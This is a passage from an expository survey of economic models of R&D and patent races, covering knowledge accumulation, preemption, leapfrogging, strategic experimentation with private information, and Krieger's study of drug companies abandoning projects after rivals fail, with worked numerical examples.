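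Grossman and Shapiro considered a more drastic intermediate prize, a patent that forces the loser of the first stage to quit. In the same example, each firm works at 0.46 until the first breakthrough, and the winner then slows to 0.36 because it has no rival. The finished product takes about 47 months on average instead of 37. At the start, each firm expects slightly more profit from this race, $187 million instead of $180 million, but anyone waiting for the product would probably prefer the original race.

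A prize for second place weakens these patterns and can reverse them if it is large enough. If the loser can copy the discovery and earn half as much as the winner, the efforts in the two-breakthrough example are 0.24 each at the start, 0.37 for the leader, 0.16 for the follower and 0.42 each if the follower catches up. The order is the same as without a second prize, but the differences are smaller. If the loser can earn as much as the winner, the follower stops work and waits to copy the discovery, while the leader continues at 0.36. If the follower somehow caught up, each firm would work at only 0.23, because each would hope the other would pay for the discovery.

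The effect of spreading prizes is harder to predict with many competitors. *Large tournament games* (Bayraktar, Cvitanić and Zhang, 2018) models a very large number of players who progress gradually and are rewarded by finishing order. When the total reward is large, very unequal prizes discourage many of the players. When it is small, making the prizes more unequal can raise average effort, up to a point. More players give up, but those who remain have more reason to work hard.

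Effort also depends on how firms pay for research. Castañeda notes that if firms commit the cost of each stage in advance, a firm works less when its rival works harder, as in Loury's race. The first breakthrough then always makes the leader speed up and the follower slow down, which Grossman and Shapiro could not prove for continuous payment. But two level firms are no longer certain to work harder in the last stage than at the start.

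Many firms also earn money throughout the contest, and how much they earn depends on who is ahead. In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) asked whether the gap between two such firms tends to grow or shrink. They mainly found that it tends to move in whichever direction raises the firms' combined payoff, which is their total profits minus the total cost of their efforts.

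This may seem surprising, since neither firm cares about the other's profit. The reason is easiest to see if progress comes in small steps. Write $V(g)$ for the expected profit of a firm that leads by $g$, so that its rival expects $V(-g)$. The leader's gain from a slightly wider gap is $V'(g)$, and the follower's gain from a slightly narrower one is $V'(-g)$. The difference between them is

$$V'(g) - V'(-g) = \frac{d}{dg}\left[V(g) + V(-g)\right]$$

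If their costs are alike, the leader therefore works harder exactly when a wider gap would increase the two firms' combined expected profit.

Suppose two firms fight a price war when they are level and earn $10 million a year each, but a firm with a long lead earns $80 million and its rival earns nothing. Joint profits are higher when the gap is wide, which encourages the leader. Now suppose the firms serve different countries and earn $50 million each when they are level, but a clear leader earns $70 million and its rival earns $10 million. Joint profits are now higher when the firms are level, so the follower gains more from closing the gap than the leader gains from widening it.

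The cost of effort can reinforce or outweigh this effect. If both firms can spend less once one has a decisive lead, the saving makes that outcome more likely. Expectations about effort can also be self-fulfilling. In computer simulations, Budd and colleagues found equilibria in which the follower works harder than the leader even though every other influence in the model favours the leader.

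## What changes when knowledge accumulates?

In a multi-stage race, a laboratory keeps its breakthroughs, but failed work on its current stage doesn't improve its chance of completing that stage. This is unrealistic for most research, since a failed experiment usually rules something out and the people who ran it learn from it. In other models, each competitor has a *knowledge stock*, the accumulated past research that raises its current chance of discovery. A laboratory can then be ahead before it reaches any milestone.

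In some models where knowledge accumulates, a follower quits as soon as it is slightly behind, while in others it works harder than the leader until it has nearly caught up.

### A head start of one month

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) studied a race in which a firm either does research at a fixed annual cost or does none. A firm's knowledge stock is the time it has spent on research, and its hazard rate rises with that time. A firm that stops cannot come back. They also assumed that a firm researching alone would expect to make money, but that if two firms carried on until one succeeded, both would expect to lose money.

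Suppose the prize is worth $1 billion, research costs $200 million a year, and each year of work adds 10 percentage points to a laboratory's annual hazard rate, which starts at zero. Ignoring discounting, a laboratory with no rival takes about four years on average and has an expected profit of $207 million. If two laboratories start together and neither quits, one of them makes the discovery after 2.8 years on average. Each spends an average of $560 million for an even chance of the prize, so each has an expected loss of $60 million.

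Suppose laboratory A starts a month before laboratory B. B would still have a 49% chance of winning if both continued to the end, but its best choice is not to start.

The early months of research are the least productive. Once a laboratory has paid for them, it may prefer to carry on even against an active rival. A reaches this point after 3.7 months of work, but B would reach it about six weeks later. During those six weeks, A is certain to stay and B expects a loss from staying, so B would quit. Both laboratories can foresee this, so A has no reason to quit earlier, and B has no reason to enter because its chance of a discovery before quitting is too small to justify the cost.

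Fudenberg and colleagues call this *ε-preemption*, after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity. A head start of one day would have the same effect as one of a month. Discovery still depends partly on chance, so preemption doesn't require a predictable race.

This result requires the race to be unprofitable for two laboratories. If research cost $170 million a year instead of $200 million, both could expect a small profit and B would stay. B could also force A out if it could bind itself to continue whatever happened, because A would then expect a loss from staying. Fudenberg and colleagues exclude such promises by considering only *subgame-perfect* equilibria, in which every firm would want to carry out its plans when the time came.

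### How a follower can get past the leader

B gives up in this example because it can never have more knowledge than A. According to Fudenberg and colleagues, even a follower with a good chance of winning needs some hope of becoming the favorite, which they call *leapfrogging*.

A model can allow leapfrogging by adding a preliminary discovery. Suppose the laboratories must identify the right protein before they can look for a drug that blocks it. A has worked on the problem for longer and is more likely to find the protein, but B may find it first by luck. B would then be ahead, and A might quit. Depending on the costs and the odds, B may drop out at the start, work until a certain date and then give up, or stay in the race unless A makes the preliminary discovery too early.

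In this version, the preliminary discovery can become less valuable to B over time. If B finds the protein early, A quits and B continues without a rival. If B finds it late, A may have accumulated so much experience that it prefers to continue.

Delayed information can also let a follower catch up. Suppose two laboratories, A and B, are competing for a prize worth $100 million. In any month, a laboratory can advance one step for $10 million or two steps for $30 million, and each sees what the other did only at the end of the month. A needs one more step to finish and B needs two. If both finish in the same month, the one that has gone further wins, and a coin toss decides a tie.

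If A were certain to take one step, B would pay $30 million to take two and get an even chance of the prize. If A were certain to take two, B would quit, and A would waste $20 million by hurrying. In equilibrium, both therefore randomize. A takes one step with probability 60% and two otherwise, while B takes two steps with probability 40% and otherwise quits. B wins 12% of the time, but its expected profit is zero.

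If B needed three steps, it would quit at once. In the model, any follower two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader then continues at the cheaper pace. Firms that are level near the finish both hurry. A larger prize makes a follower one step behind more willing to compete and makes leapfrogging more likely.

Competition weakens as firms learn of each other's progress more quickly. If the delay in learning of a rival's progress halves, a follower competes only if it is within half a step of the leader, and as the delay shrinks to zero, the result approaches ε-preemption. Fudenberg and colleagues allow that a follower's expected profit could be positive if discovery depends enough on chance and the delay is long enough.

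### A race without luck

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) describes two competitors who take turns moving toward a finish line. Each sees every move, and a given amount of spending always buys the same amount of progress. In this model, the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. The rival affects the winner's behavior only at the beginning, if at all.

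Suppose the prize is worth 10, and covering $d$ steps in one turn costs $d^2$. A competitor would pay 9 to cover the last three steps in one turn, but not 16 to cover the last four. If A is three steps from the finish and B is four, B never moves, because it would lose money by finishing in one turn, and if it came any closer, A would finish immediately. A can therefore take one step per turn and spend 3 in total instead of 9.

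If both rivals are five steps away, the one that moves first takes two steps at once, which costs 4. The other gives up, and the first mover takes the last three steps one at a time. It spends 7 in total, instead of the 5 it would spend with no rival, because it took the first two steps together.

In the first of these cases A spends only 3, but it must be able to spend 9 if B challenges it. If A could not raise the money, B could safely move closer. A's ability to speed up keeps B out. An observer who looked only at spending would see A moving slowly and B doing nothing, and might wrongly conclude that there was no rivalry.

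Vickers points out that in such a race, a competitor that values the prize more, is more patient or does research more efficiently can deter a rival that is closer to the finish. Vickers solves an example in which turns become very short, speed is proportional to the square root of spending, and both competitors discount the future equally. In that case, a competitor that values the prize four times as much as its rival can start up to twice as far from the finish and still win. This could matter for an established monopolist, which may value a new patent more than a potential entrant does. Vickers describes the lack of uncertainty as the least satisfactory aspect of the model.

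### A follower that works harder

In practice, firms that fall behind don't always give up so easily. When the chip company Transmeta unveiled a low-power processor in 2000, Intel promised to match its power consumption by the middle of the following year. Doraszelski uses this example to argue that existing models were incomplete, and offers one in which firms accumulate knowledge and also choose how hard to work.

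A firm's knowledge stock, $z$, grows with its effort, $u$, and depreciates at a rate $\delta$:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = u - \delta z$$

In Doraszelski's main examples, $\delta$ is 0.2, so a firm that stopped work would lose about 18% of its knowledge in a year. This could happen because researchers leave and take their experience with them. The firm's hazard rate combines its present effort with its stock:

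$$h = \lambda u + \gamma z^{\psi}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the effectiveness of present effort and $\gamma$ is the effectiveness of past effort. If $\gamma$ is zero, the race is memoryless. The exponent $\psi$ determines the returns to knowledge. Each unit of knowledge adds the same amount to the hazard rate if $\psi$ is 1, and more than the last unit did if $\psi$ is 2.

The same equations can describe a laboratory that grows bacterial cultures. The stock is then the number of experiments in progress, and $\delta$ is the rate at which they finish. Starting an experiment today raises the chance of discovery later, when its results arrive.

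Write $V$ for a firm's expected profit, which now depends on both firms' stocks, and suppose again that effort costs $u^2/2$. If the winner receives $W$, the loser receives $B$, and the rival has a hazard rate $k$ and a stock $y$, then

$$rV = h(W - V) + k(B - V) - \frac{u^2}{2} + \frac{\partial V}{\partial z}\frac{dz}{dt} + \frac{\partial V}{\partial y}\frac{dy}{dt}$$

This is a *Bellman equation*. Its left side is the annual return that the firm should require from an asset worth $V$. Its right side is the return it expects from being in the race: the gain from winning, the change in value if the rival wins, the cost of effort, and the effects of changes in the two stocks. The firm's best effort is

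$$u = \lambda(W - V) + \frac{\partial V}{\partial z}$$

In the memoryless race, effort was just $W - V$. When knowledge accumulates, effort also includes the value of having a little more knowledge tomorrow if today's work doesn't succeed.

### Why the leader eases off

A simplified version shows why a leader may value extra knowledge less than a follower does. Suppose only the stock affects the hazard rate, each unit of knowledge adds 1 to it, and knowledge never depreciates. Suppose also that both firms will do no more research after today and that the winner takes everything. A firm with stock $z$ and a rival with stock $y$ then expects a profit of

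$$V = \frac{zW}{r + z + y} \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\partial V}{\partial z} = \frac{(r + y)W}{(r + z + y)^2}$$

The denominator is the same for both firms, so extra knowledge is worth more to the follower, whose rival has the larger stock. With a prize of $1 billion, a discount rate of 10%, and stocks of 1.0 and 0.2, adding 0.01 to a firm's own hazard rate is worth about $6.5 million to the follower but only $1.8 million to the leader. The leader will probably win soon even without the increase, whereas the follower gains a better chance of taking the prize from the leader.

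A firm tends to cut back on R&D as its own stock of knowledge grows, which Doraszelski calls the *pure knowledge effect*. This happens even without a rival, because the firm has less to gain from further work if its past research is already likely to produce the discovery.

Increasing returns to knowledge can temporarily reverse the comparison, so that the leader gains more from extra knowledge than the follower does. If the hazard rate is $z^2$ in the simplified race, this happens whenever the product of the two stocks is less than the discount rate. With stocks of 0.4 and 0.1, a little more knowledge is worth 1.7 times as much to the leader as to the follower, but with stocks of 1.0 and 0.6, it is worth 1.4 times as much to the follower as to the leader. A follower that starts with almost no knowledge may therefore work less than the leader at first and more later.

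### Solving the full race

In the full model, both firms keep doing research and anticipate each other's reactions, and no formula gives the equilibrium. Doraszelski therefore approximates $V$ with a polynomial in the two stocks, typically with 144 coefficients. A computer finds the coefficients that satisfy the Bellman equation at 144 chosen combinations of stocks, a technique called *collocation*. Doraszelski then checks the equation at 900 other combinations. In the main examples, the errors are around a ten-millionth of the prize or smaller. The slope of the polynomial gives each firm's effort, which can be used to simulate the race over time.

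Doraszelski solved the model for 1,458 combinations of assumptions and discarded about 3% of the solutions because they were too inaccurate. Less than 1% contradicted some of the general results, and Doraszelski discarded these too after tracing the contradictions to numerical problems. The results are therefore patterns in a large set of computed examples rather than theorems.

When returns were constant, a firm always spent less as its own stock of knowledge grew, and the follower always spent more than the leader, so the gap between them closed. A leader that was far enough ahead might let its stock shrink for a time. With increasing returns, the follower outspent the leader in every position in only 13% of cases. But the gap closed in every position in 68% of cases, because depreciation takes more from a larger stock and so slows the leader.

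A follower can catch up in knowledge and still lose the race. In one of Doraszelski's examples, the leader starts with one and a half times the stock of knowledge that both firms would eventually reach, and the follower starts with none. The follower works harder throughout but wins only 28% of the time. If the race ends very early, the follower's chance of having won is about 14%. The leader can ease off because doing so doesn't reduce its chance of winning by much.

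A firm's response to its rival's progress is less regular. The firm tends to speed up if its own stock of knowledge is large and slow down if it is small. Speeding up makes sense because a rival close to success will probably end the race soon, so the firm will not have to pay for its higher effort for long. A larger prize also makes speeding up more likely. In one example, multiplying the prize by 100 changes the response from slowing down to speeding up. These reactions are usually weaker than the effect of a firm's own stock.

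### Conditions for catch-up

The two accounts of accumulated knowledge differ largely because the follower has different options in each. In Fudenberg and colleagues' basic model, the follower can only pay a fixed annual cost or quit, so it can neither speed up nor save money by doing just a little research. In Doraszelski's model, effort has no fixed cost and the first small amount costs almost nothing, so the follower always has a reason to do some research. Adding a fixed cost large enough to make the race unprofitable for two firms could lead the follower to quit in that model too.

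The contrast with multi-stage races comes mainly from how a lead helps the leader. In a multi-stage race, the leader's earlier breakthroughs can't win the race without further effort, so it has to keep working to use its lead, while the discouragement effect slows the follower. In Doraszelski's race, the leader's stock of knowledge can produce the discovery even if the leader does nothing.

Doraszelski acknowledges that this last assumption is questionable. A referee compared it to earning a PhD and then making great discoveries from the couch. If knowledge instead makes present effort more effective, the leader has more reason to work. Suppose the leader's effort is twice as effective as its rival's, the two firms' knowledge no longer changes, and the prize, costs and discount rate are as in the earlier examples. The leader then chooses an effort of 0.54 and the follower 0.43. Catch-up is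 therefore more plausible when past work keeps producing results by itself, as experiments already in progress do, than when knowledge helps only those still working on the problem.

Steinmetz (2008), in *Competition, Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation*, adapts Doraszelski's hazard rate to a race with many prizes, in which two firms keep improving their production methods and compete on price. A leader's effort rises as its lead grows if knowledge does not accumulate, but if it does, the level toward which the leader's effort tends falls as its lead grows. Steinmetz derives the result for accumulated knowledge by holding the gap between the firms fixed, so it describes their behavior between innovations and does not fully solve the contest.

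But even without accumulated knowledge, the follower in Steinmetz's model works harder than the leader, because the leader already earns a profit and gains relatively little from improving further. Doraszelski cites evidence from several industries that a trailing firm outspends a leading one, but this evidence alone doesn't show that accumulated knowledge is the reason. A better test would compare firms with the same current spending and milestones but different amounts of past research, to see whether those with more are more likely to succeed.

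| | Memoryless race | Multi-stage race | Knowledge-stock race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be ahead? | Nobody | The firm with more breakthroughs | The firm with more accumulated research, even if it has made no breakthrough |
| Who works harder? | Otherwise identical firms work equally hard, whatever they did before | Usually the leader | The follower in Doraszelski's model with constant returns; the leader may do so early on if returns increase. In Fudenberg and colleagues' basic model, the follower quits |
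| How does effort move over time? | It stays constant if there is no deadline and firms discount the prize and costs alike | It changes when someone makes a breakthrough, and is usually highest when both firms are level near the finish | Each firm tends to ease off as its stock grows, though effort may rise first if returns increase |
| What evidence would point to it? | Past research does not help to predict the next discovery, and spending does not respond to a rival's progress | Spending changes at breakthroughs but not between them, and a firm that falls behind cuts back | Past research predicts discoveries even between milestones, and a leader eases off as its knowledge grows |

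## What do rivals do when nobody knows whether discovery is easy, hard or impossible?

The models in the last three sections assume that everyone knows the discovery is possible. A laboratory that doubts this should become more pessimistic with each failure, whether its own or a rival's, so it has to decide when to give up as well as how hard to work.

### The belief at which research stops

In the earlier example, the directors of the two laboratories think there is a 50% chance that a drug can block their protein. If one can, each laboratory has a hazard rate of 10% a month.

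Write $p$ for the initial belief that the discovery is feasible, $X$ for everyone's total effort so far, and $\lambda$ for the hazard rate that each unit of effort adds if the discovery is feasible. A feasible project would have failed up to now with probability $e^{-\lambda X}$, so by Bayes' rule the belief that the project is feasible is now

$$\frac{p\,e^{-\lambda X}}{1 - p + p\,e^{-\lambda X}}$$

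After one laboratory has failed for ten months, $\lambda X$ is 1 and the belief has fallen from 50% to 27%. After twenty months, the belief is 12%.

A laboratory should continue as long as the next unit of effort is worth its cost, $c$. If the prize is $V$, a unit of effort brings in $\lambda V$ times the belief on average, so the laboratory should stop when the belief falls to $c/(\lambda V)$. With a prize of $1 billion and a cost of $20 million a month, this threshold is 20%. A laboratory working alone reaches it after about 14 months, when $\lambda X$ is 1.39.

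The laboratory needs to consider just the next month. Failure can only make it more pessimistic about making a discovery, so if the next month of research isn't worth paying for, no later month will be.

Now suppose both laboratories are working, and each would hear at once if the other succeeded. Each month without a discovery then adds two failures instead of one, so the belief that the protein can be blocked falls to 20% after seven months. B's presence doesn't change the belief at which A should stop, because a month of A's work still costs the same and has the same chance of success for a given belief. The two laboratories therefore do the same total research as one would, in half the time. In either case, the chance of a discovery is 37.5%, and if the protein can be blocked, they will wrongly give up one time in four.

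Directors may also be unsure whether a feasible discovery is easy or hard. In the next table, one laboratory works alone, and its directors initially think the discovery is equally likely to be easy, hard or impossible.

| Months of failure | Easy (20% a month) | Hard (5% a month) | Impossible | Estimated hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 6 | 15% | 36% | 49% | 4.8% |
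| 12 | 6% | 33% | 61% | 2.8% |
| 24 | 1% | 23% | 76% | 1.3% |

A year of failure almost rules out an easy discovery but is only weak evidence against a hard one. If research costs $20 million a month, the laboratory should stop after about 16 months, when the estimated hazard rate falls to 2%. If the directors knew that the discovery was possible, their estimate could never fall below 5%, and they should continue until they succeeded.

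### More rivals, faster pessimism

Laboratories in these examples either work at a fixed speed or quit. Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, let firms vary their effort in a race with an unknown hazard rate. As time passes without success, the firms become more pessimistic, reduce their effort and may leave the race.

In Malueg and Tsutsui's model, firms with a given belief tend to work harder when they have more rivals, as in Lee and Wilde's race. But more rivals also produce more failures, so firms become pessimistic about feasibility faster. If each laboratory has a hazard rate of 10% a month when the drug is feasible, then after six months without success, two laboratories should put the chance that it is feasible at 23%, but five should put it at only 5%. Each of the five may work harder than each of the two at first, and less hard later. Malueg and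 Tsutsui therefore found no general answer to whether more competition makes each firm work harder at a given date.

### When a rival's success is good news

In the multi-stage races described earlier, a rival's breakthrough is always bad news for the follower. Choi (1991) pointed out in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* that it can also be encouraging, because it suggests that the project may be easier than the follower thought. The follower is further behind but has more reason to believe that the work will succeed.

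Suppose the drug takes two breakthroughs, and nobody knows whether both are possible or neither is. If they are possible, each laboratory makes each breakthrough at a rate of 10% a month. The prize is $1 billion, research costs each laboratory $20 million a month, nobody discounts the future, and a laboratory that quits can't return.

When B makes the first breakthrough, A learns that the drug is feasible. But A must now make two breakthroughs before B makes one, which happens only a quarter of the time. A expects a profit of $100 million.

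B's success is good news for A only if A was less than about 72% sure beforehand that the drug was feasible. If A was 90% sure, its expected profit was $184 million, and B's success lowers it. If A was 50% sure, its expected profit was $29 million, and B's success more than triples it. Encouragement therefore matters more than position when firms have serious doubts and the follower still has a reasonable chance of catching up.

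If a laboratory announces an early breakthrough, a rival that was about to quit could decide to continue. Choi suggests that this may help to explain why firms sometimes shelve innovations.

### Letting someone else do the research

A laboratory may prefer to let a rival do the research that could show whether a discovery is possible. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) studies this temptation in a setting where each player chooses between a safe option with a known return and a risky one that may never yield anything. Everyone sees everyone else's results, and there is no winner-take-all prize, so one player's success doesn't prevent another's. Economists call such choices "bandit" problems, after slot machines.

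Suppose the drug is worth $1 billion to each of the two laboratories, whoever finds it. A success is then worth $2 billion to the pair, so they should continue until their belief that the drug is feasible falls to 10%, which takes 22 laboratory-months of failure. But a laboratory that counts only its own gain will stop at 20%, after 14 laboratory-months. If the drug is feasible, they will miss it 25% of the time instead of 11%. Even while the belief is above 20%, each laboratory would rather wait for the other to do the work.

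Keller and colleagues proved that players experiment too little in every equilibrium where they base their choices only on their current shared belief. They also proved that the players cannot all follow a simple rule of working until the belief falls to a certain level. Players do better when they take turns and share the burden more equally. Keller and colleagues found that players who switch roles infinitely often can do nearly the right amount of research, but they still do it too slowly.

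An "encouragement effect" sometimes partly offsets free-riding. *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010) describes this effect, in which a pioneer continues past the point where it would stop if it were alone. Continuing makes sense only if the pioneer's work could bring other players back and their later work would benefit the pioneer.

In a winner-take-all race, waiting is riskier because a rival may take the prize. But if the race has two stages, a laboratory can let its rival prove the project viable and still hope to overtake it. Dosis and Muthoo (2019), in *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition*, found that the outcome depends on the product's value. When the value is relatively low, firms stop at the belief about the project's viability that is best for society, although they may do too much research along the way. When it is relatively high, free-riding may lead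 them to do less research and stop too early. A fall in the product's value can even increase experimentation.

The two-breakthrough example can produce a similar result. If the prize is $610 million, it is just worthwhile for a follower to stay in the race after its rival's first breakthrough, and the leader's position is worth $308 million. If the prize is $590 million, the follower quits, and the leader's position is worth $390 million because the leader has no competition. The smaller prize therefore gives both laboratories more reason to look for the first breakthrough. It is worthwhile for both to keep searching until their estimate of the probability that the drug is feasible falls to 51%, compared with 65% for the larger prize.

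### Quitting because a rival quits

In all these examples, the laboratories start with the same beliefs. Real laboratories often have private evidence, such as unpublished experimental results, and can learn about a rival's evidence only from what the rival does.

Moscarini and Squintani (2010), in *Competitive experimentation with private information*, modeled a winner-take-all race between two firms, each of which starts with a private signal of how promising the project is. Each firm then sees only whether its rival has won or quit, and quitting is permanent. While the rival stays in, the firm infers that the rival's signal must be fairly good. If the rival quits, the firm learns that the signal was only just good enough to keep the rival in the race until then.

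Suppose B's early results could be poor, fair or excellent. Fair results occur 30% of the time whether the project is feasible or impossible. Excellent results occur 40% of the time if it is feasible and 10% of the time if it is impossible. A knows that B would already have quit if its results had been poor and would quit this month if they were fair.

Suppose A's other evidence, including the failures so far, puts the odds that the project is feasible at one to five. While B stays, A should multiply these odds by 0.7/0.4, which gives a belief of 26%. If B then quits, A learns that B's results were only fair. Fair results are equally likely whether or not the project is feasible, so A's belief falls to 17%. If A's threshold for quitting is 20%, it should quit immediately, and it will wish it had left earlier.

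Moscarini and Squintani call this the *survivor's curse*. They also describe a "quitter's curse", in which a firm quits and then regrets it when its rival carries on, because this shows that the rival's evidence was better than the quitter had assumed. A firm with only moderately promising evidence may enter the race only if its rival does.

If all the evidence were public, a firm with higher costs or a smaller prize would normally leave first. With private evidence, two quite different firms may leave almost together, and Moscarini and Squintani propose this as a simple test for private information. Their example is "fifth-generation" computers, which teams in Japan, the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe pursued from the mid-1980s and abandoned in the early 1990s. But everyone could see that the few machines the teams built sold badly, so the example isn't conclusive evidence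 of a survivor's curse.

Firms also draw different conclusions from a rival's behavior depending on whether they can see its results. *On Games of Strategic Experimentation* (Rosenberg, Salomon and Vieille, 2010) compares the two cases when one player's success doesn't end the contest. Suppose the players' projects are likely to succeed or fail together. If results are public, a rival's lack of success makes a player pessimistic more quickly. If only decisions to quit are public, a rival that stays may have succeeded already, so the player becomes pessimistic more slowly until the rival quits, when the player's optimism drops suddenly.

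### When the better-informed firm does worse

*Startups and Upstarts* (Awaya and Krishna, 2021) shows that a firm with better evidence can win less often than its rival. In the model, an established firm and a startup have the same costs, abilities and prize, but the established firm has a more accurate private signal of whether the discovery is feasible. Each firm can see when the other quits, and a firm that quits cannot return.

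Suppose both firms start with a belief of 50%, and each runs a private test. The established firm's test is right 85% of the time and the startup's 70%. As before, the stopping belief is 20%, and a feasible project has a hazard rate of 10% a month for each firm.

If the established firm's test is negative, its belief falls to 15%, so it stays out. The startup notices that the firm has stayed out. If the startup's own test was also negative, its belief falls to 7%, and it stays out too. If its own test was positive, the two results together put its belief at 29%, so it works alone for about five months.

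If the established firm's test is positive, both firms work. Each learns about the other's test result by seeing whether the other stays in the race, and eventually they quit together. The startup therefore sometimes works alone, but the established firm never does. The startup makes the discovery in 22% of cases and the established firm in 20%. If each were the only firm in the field, the established firm would succeed 41% of the time and the startup 38%.

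The established firm would want to join the startup if it knew that the startup's test was positive. But to find out, it would have to enter and see how long the startup stayed. A startup with a negative test would take this entry as a sign that the established firm's test was positive, and would stay for 11 months. By then, both firms would have gone so long without a discovery that continuing wouldn't be worthwhile even if the startup's test had been positive. The startup can learn what the established firm knows at no cost, but the established firm would take too long to learn what the startup knows for the attempt to be worthwhile.

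Awaya and Krishna prove that each firm's expected profit rises with the accuracy of its own signal, so the established firm would not do better if it knew less. They advise against firing experienced researchers. The better-informed firm has a lower expected profit than its rival only because firms can see each other quit. If they couldn't, it would have the higher expected profit.

When the established firm's information is much better, this is the only equilibrium. When the firms are almost equally well informed, another equilibrium exists with their roles reversed, so we can't tell from the theory which firm has the advantage. Unlike the players in Keller and colleagues' model, these firms do more research than would maximize their joint profit.

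The model can also explain why some startups pursue ideas that established companies have rejected. A startup with encouraging evidence of its own can be right to continue even after taking the established company's pessimism into account, so its persistence is not necessarily overconfidence.

### How drug companies react to a competitor's failure

A competitor's failure leaves fewer rivals for the same market, which is a reason to continue, but it may also show that the approach doesn't work. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) measured which effect was stronger in about 10,640 drug projects between 1997 and 2014. Each project was a drug in phase II trials for a particular disease. These trials are usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients.

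Krieger compared projects whose competitors had announced a failure in the previous two quarters with projects for the same disease that had spent equally long in phase II without such news. Krieger also recorded whether the failed drug targeted the same disease and whether it worked through the same biological mechanism.

When another company's drug for the same disease with the same mechanism failed, a company became 109% more likely to abandon its own project in a given quarter. The increase was 17% when the failed drug had the same mechanism but was for a different disease. There was no significant change on average when the failed drug was for the same disease but used a different mechanism, in which case the company lost a competitor but learned little about its own drug. These increases are relative to a low base of about 1.2% of projects abandoned per quarter, so most projects continued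 even after the most discouraging failures.

Learning from a rival's failure probably outweighed the reduced competition because many companies were usually developing drugs for the same disease. Losing one of many rivals adds little to the expected prize, but one failure can cast doubt on every drug that uses the same mechanism. Where there were relatively few competitors, companies became less likely to quit after a rival with a different mechanism failed. A failure in the same disease is more informative than one in another disease, because patients and doctors may accept a side effect when treating one condition but not another.

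The results also fit the prediction that news matters less to a company that has good evidence of its own. Among projects that had already reached phase III, Krieger found no significant response to phase II failures.

Two similar drugs could fail for the same reason, with each company finding out from its own trial. Krieger therefore repeated the analysis with projects that had entered phase II recently and were unlikely to have finished a trial, and found similar effects. Companies also didn't become more likely to quit in the months before a competitor's announcement. These checks make that explanation less plausible, although competitors' failures weren't randomly assigned to companies.

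Some companies have cited a rival's failure as a reason for stopping their own trials. After Incyte announced in 2018 that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed, NewLink Genetics stopped a melanoma trial of a drug with the same target and cited Incyte's result. Bristol-Myers Squibb ended three trials of its own drug of this type, which it had acquired in a $1.25 billion deal.

The prospect of learning from competitors' failures can also make a field more attractive. Companies with more competitors using the same mechanism abandoned phase II projects more often. Krieger interprets this as a sign that they were willing to test riskier drugs when they expected to learn from others. This may make sense for each company but leave too many of them testing the same idea.

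Krieger roughly estimated that if companies hadn't learned from competitors, they would have abandoned 5% fewer projects and kept phase II projects going for 3.7% more project-quarters, at a cost of over $2 billion. The estimate assumes that companies would have started the same projects, and it can't show how many of the abandoned drugs would have worked.

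## What do rivals do when nobody knows how much progress is needed?

Competitors may be sure that a discovery is possible and still not know how much work it will take. In the earlier example of a drug that must reach an unknown potency, a year of failure could make success look closer or further away, depending on where the directors thought the finish might be. How rivals respond depends on how likely they think each possible finish is, and on whether they all have to reach the same one.

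### The chance of finishing per unit of progress

The earlier formula for the hazard rate also works with progress in place of time. It then starts from a laboratory's initial probability that $x$ units of research would be enough. The result, $h(x)$, is the laboratory's chance of finishing per further unit after $x$ units without success. Its chance per year is $h(x)$ times the number of units it completes in a year.

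If a laboratory's belief about how much progress it needs is exponential, its chance of success with the next unit of progress stays constant. A laboratory that expects to need 50 units has a 2% chance with each one, however many have already failed, so its race is memoryless.

With a uniform belief the chance rises, as it did in the earlier example with 20 equally likely notches of potency.

If a laboratory's belief about the work required is heavy-tailed, meaning that it gives substantial probability to very large amounts, the chance that the next unit of research will finish the project falls as unsuccessful work accumulates. Suppose the laboratory always thinks it has an even chance of finishing before its total research doubles. After 10 units, it thinks it has an even chance of finishing within the next 10, but after 100 units it would need another 100 for the same chance.

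These differences affect when a laboratory should give up. Suppose each of the 20 notches costs $1 million to try and the prize is $15 million. The first notch has a 5% chance of success, so its expected return is $750,000, less than it costs. But a laboratory that keeps going is certain to win the prize, and will spend $10.5 million on average. It should start, and it should never quit, because each failure improves the odds for the next notch. If it doubted that the discovery was possible, it would need to consider only whether the next notch's expected return exceeds its cost, but here that rule would wrongly stop it from starting.

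In *Duplicative search*, Matros and Smirnov (2016) found the same persistence in a model where two rivals look for a treasure that is equally likely to be anywhere on an island. Once the rivals start, they continue until they find it or have searched everywhere.

### A finish that recedes and approaches

Sometimes a laboratory doesn't know even roughly how much work is necessary. Suppose it thinks the requirement is somewhere between 1 and 1,000 units, and gives a probability of one-third to each of the ranges 1–10, 10–100 and 100–1,000. If it also spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale within each range, its belief is *log-uniform*, and its chance of finishing per unit is

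$$h(x) = \frac{1}{x \ln(1000/x)}$$

This is 0.022 after 10 units and 0.004 after 100.

Now suppose the laboratory keeps expanding, so that its total research triples every year. It then completes $x \ln 3$ units a year at the moment when its total is $x$. Multiplying this by $h(x)$ cancels the $x$, and the chance per year is

$$\frac{\ln 3}{\ln(1000/x)}$$

This rises from 0.24 at 10 units to 0.48 at 100. These figures are also the exact probabilities of finishing within the coming year, because the belief is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

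| Research completed | Chance of finishing per unit | Expected further units | Chance of finishing in the next year | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 2.2% | 205 | 24% | 25 months |
| 30 units | 1.0% | 247 | 31% | 19 months |
| 100 units | 0.4% | 291 | 48% | 13 months |
| 300 units | 0.3% | 281 | 91% | 7 months |

As the laboratory progresses from 10 to 100 units, its estimate of the remaining work rises by more than 40%, while its estimate of the remaining time halves. Two people with the same belief could therefore disagree about whether the finish is getting closer, if one measures the distance in units and the other in months.

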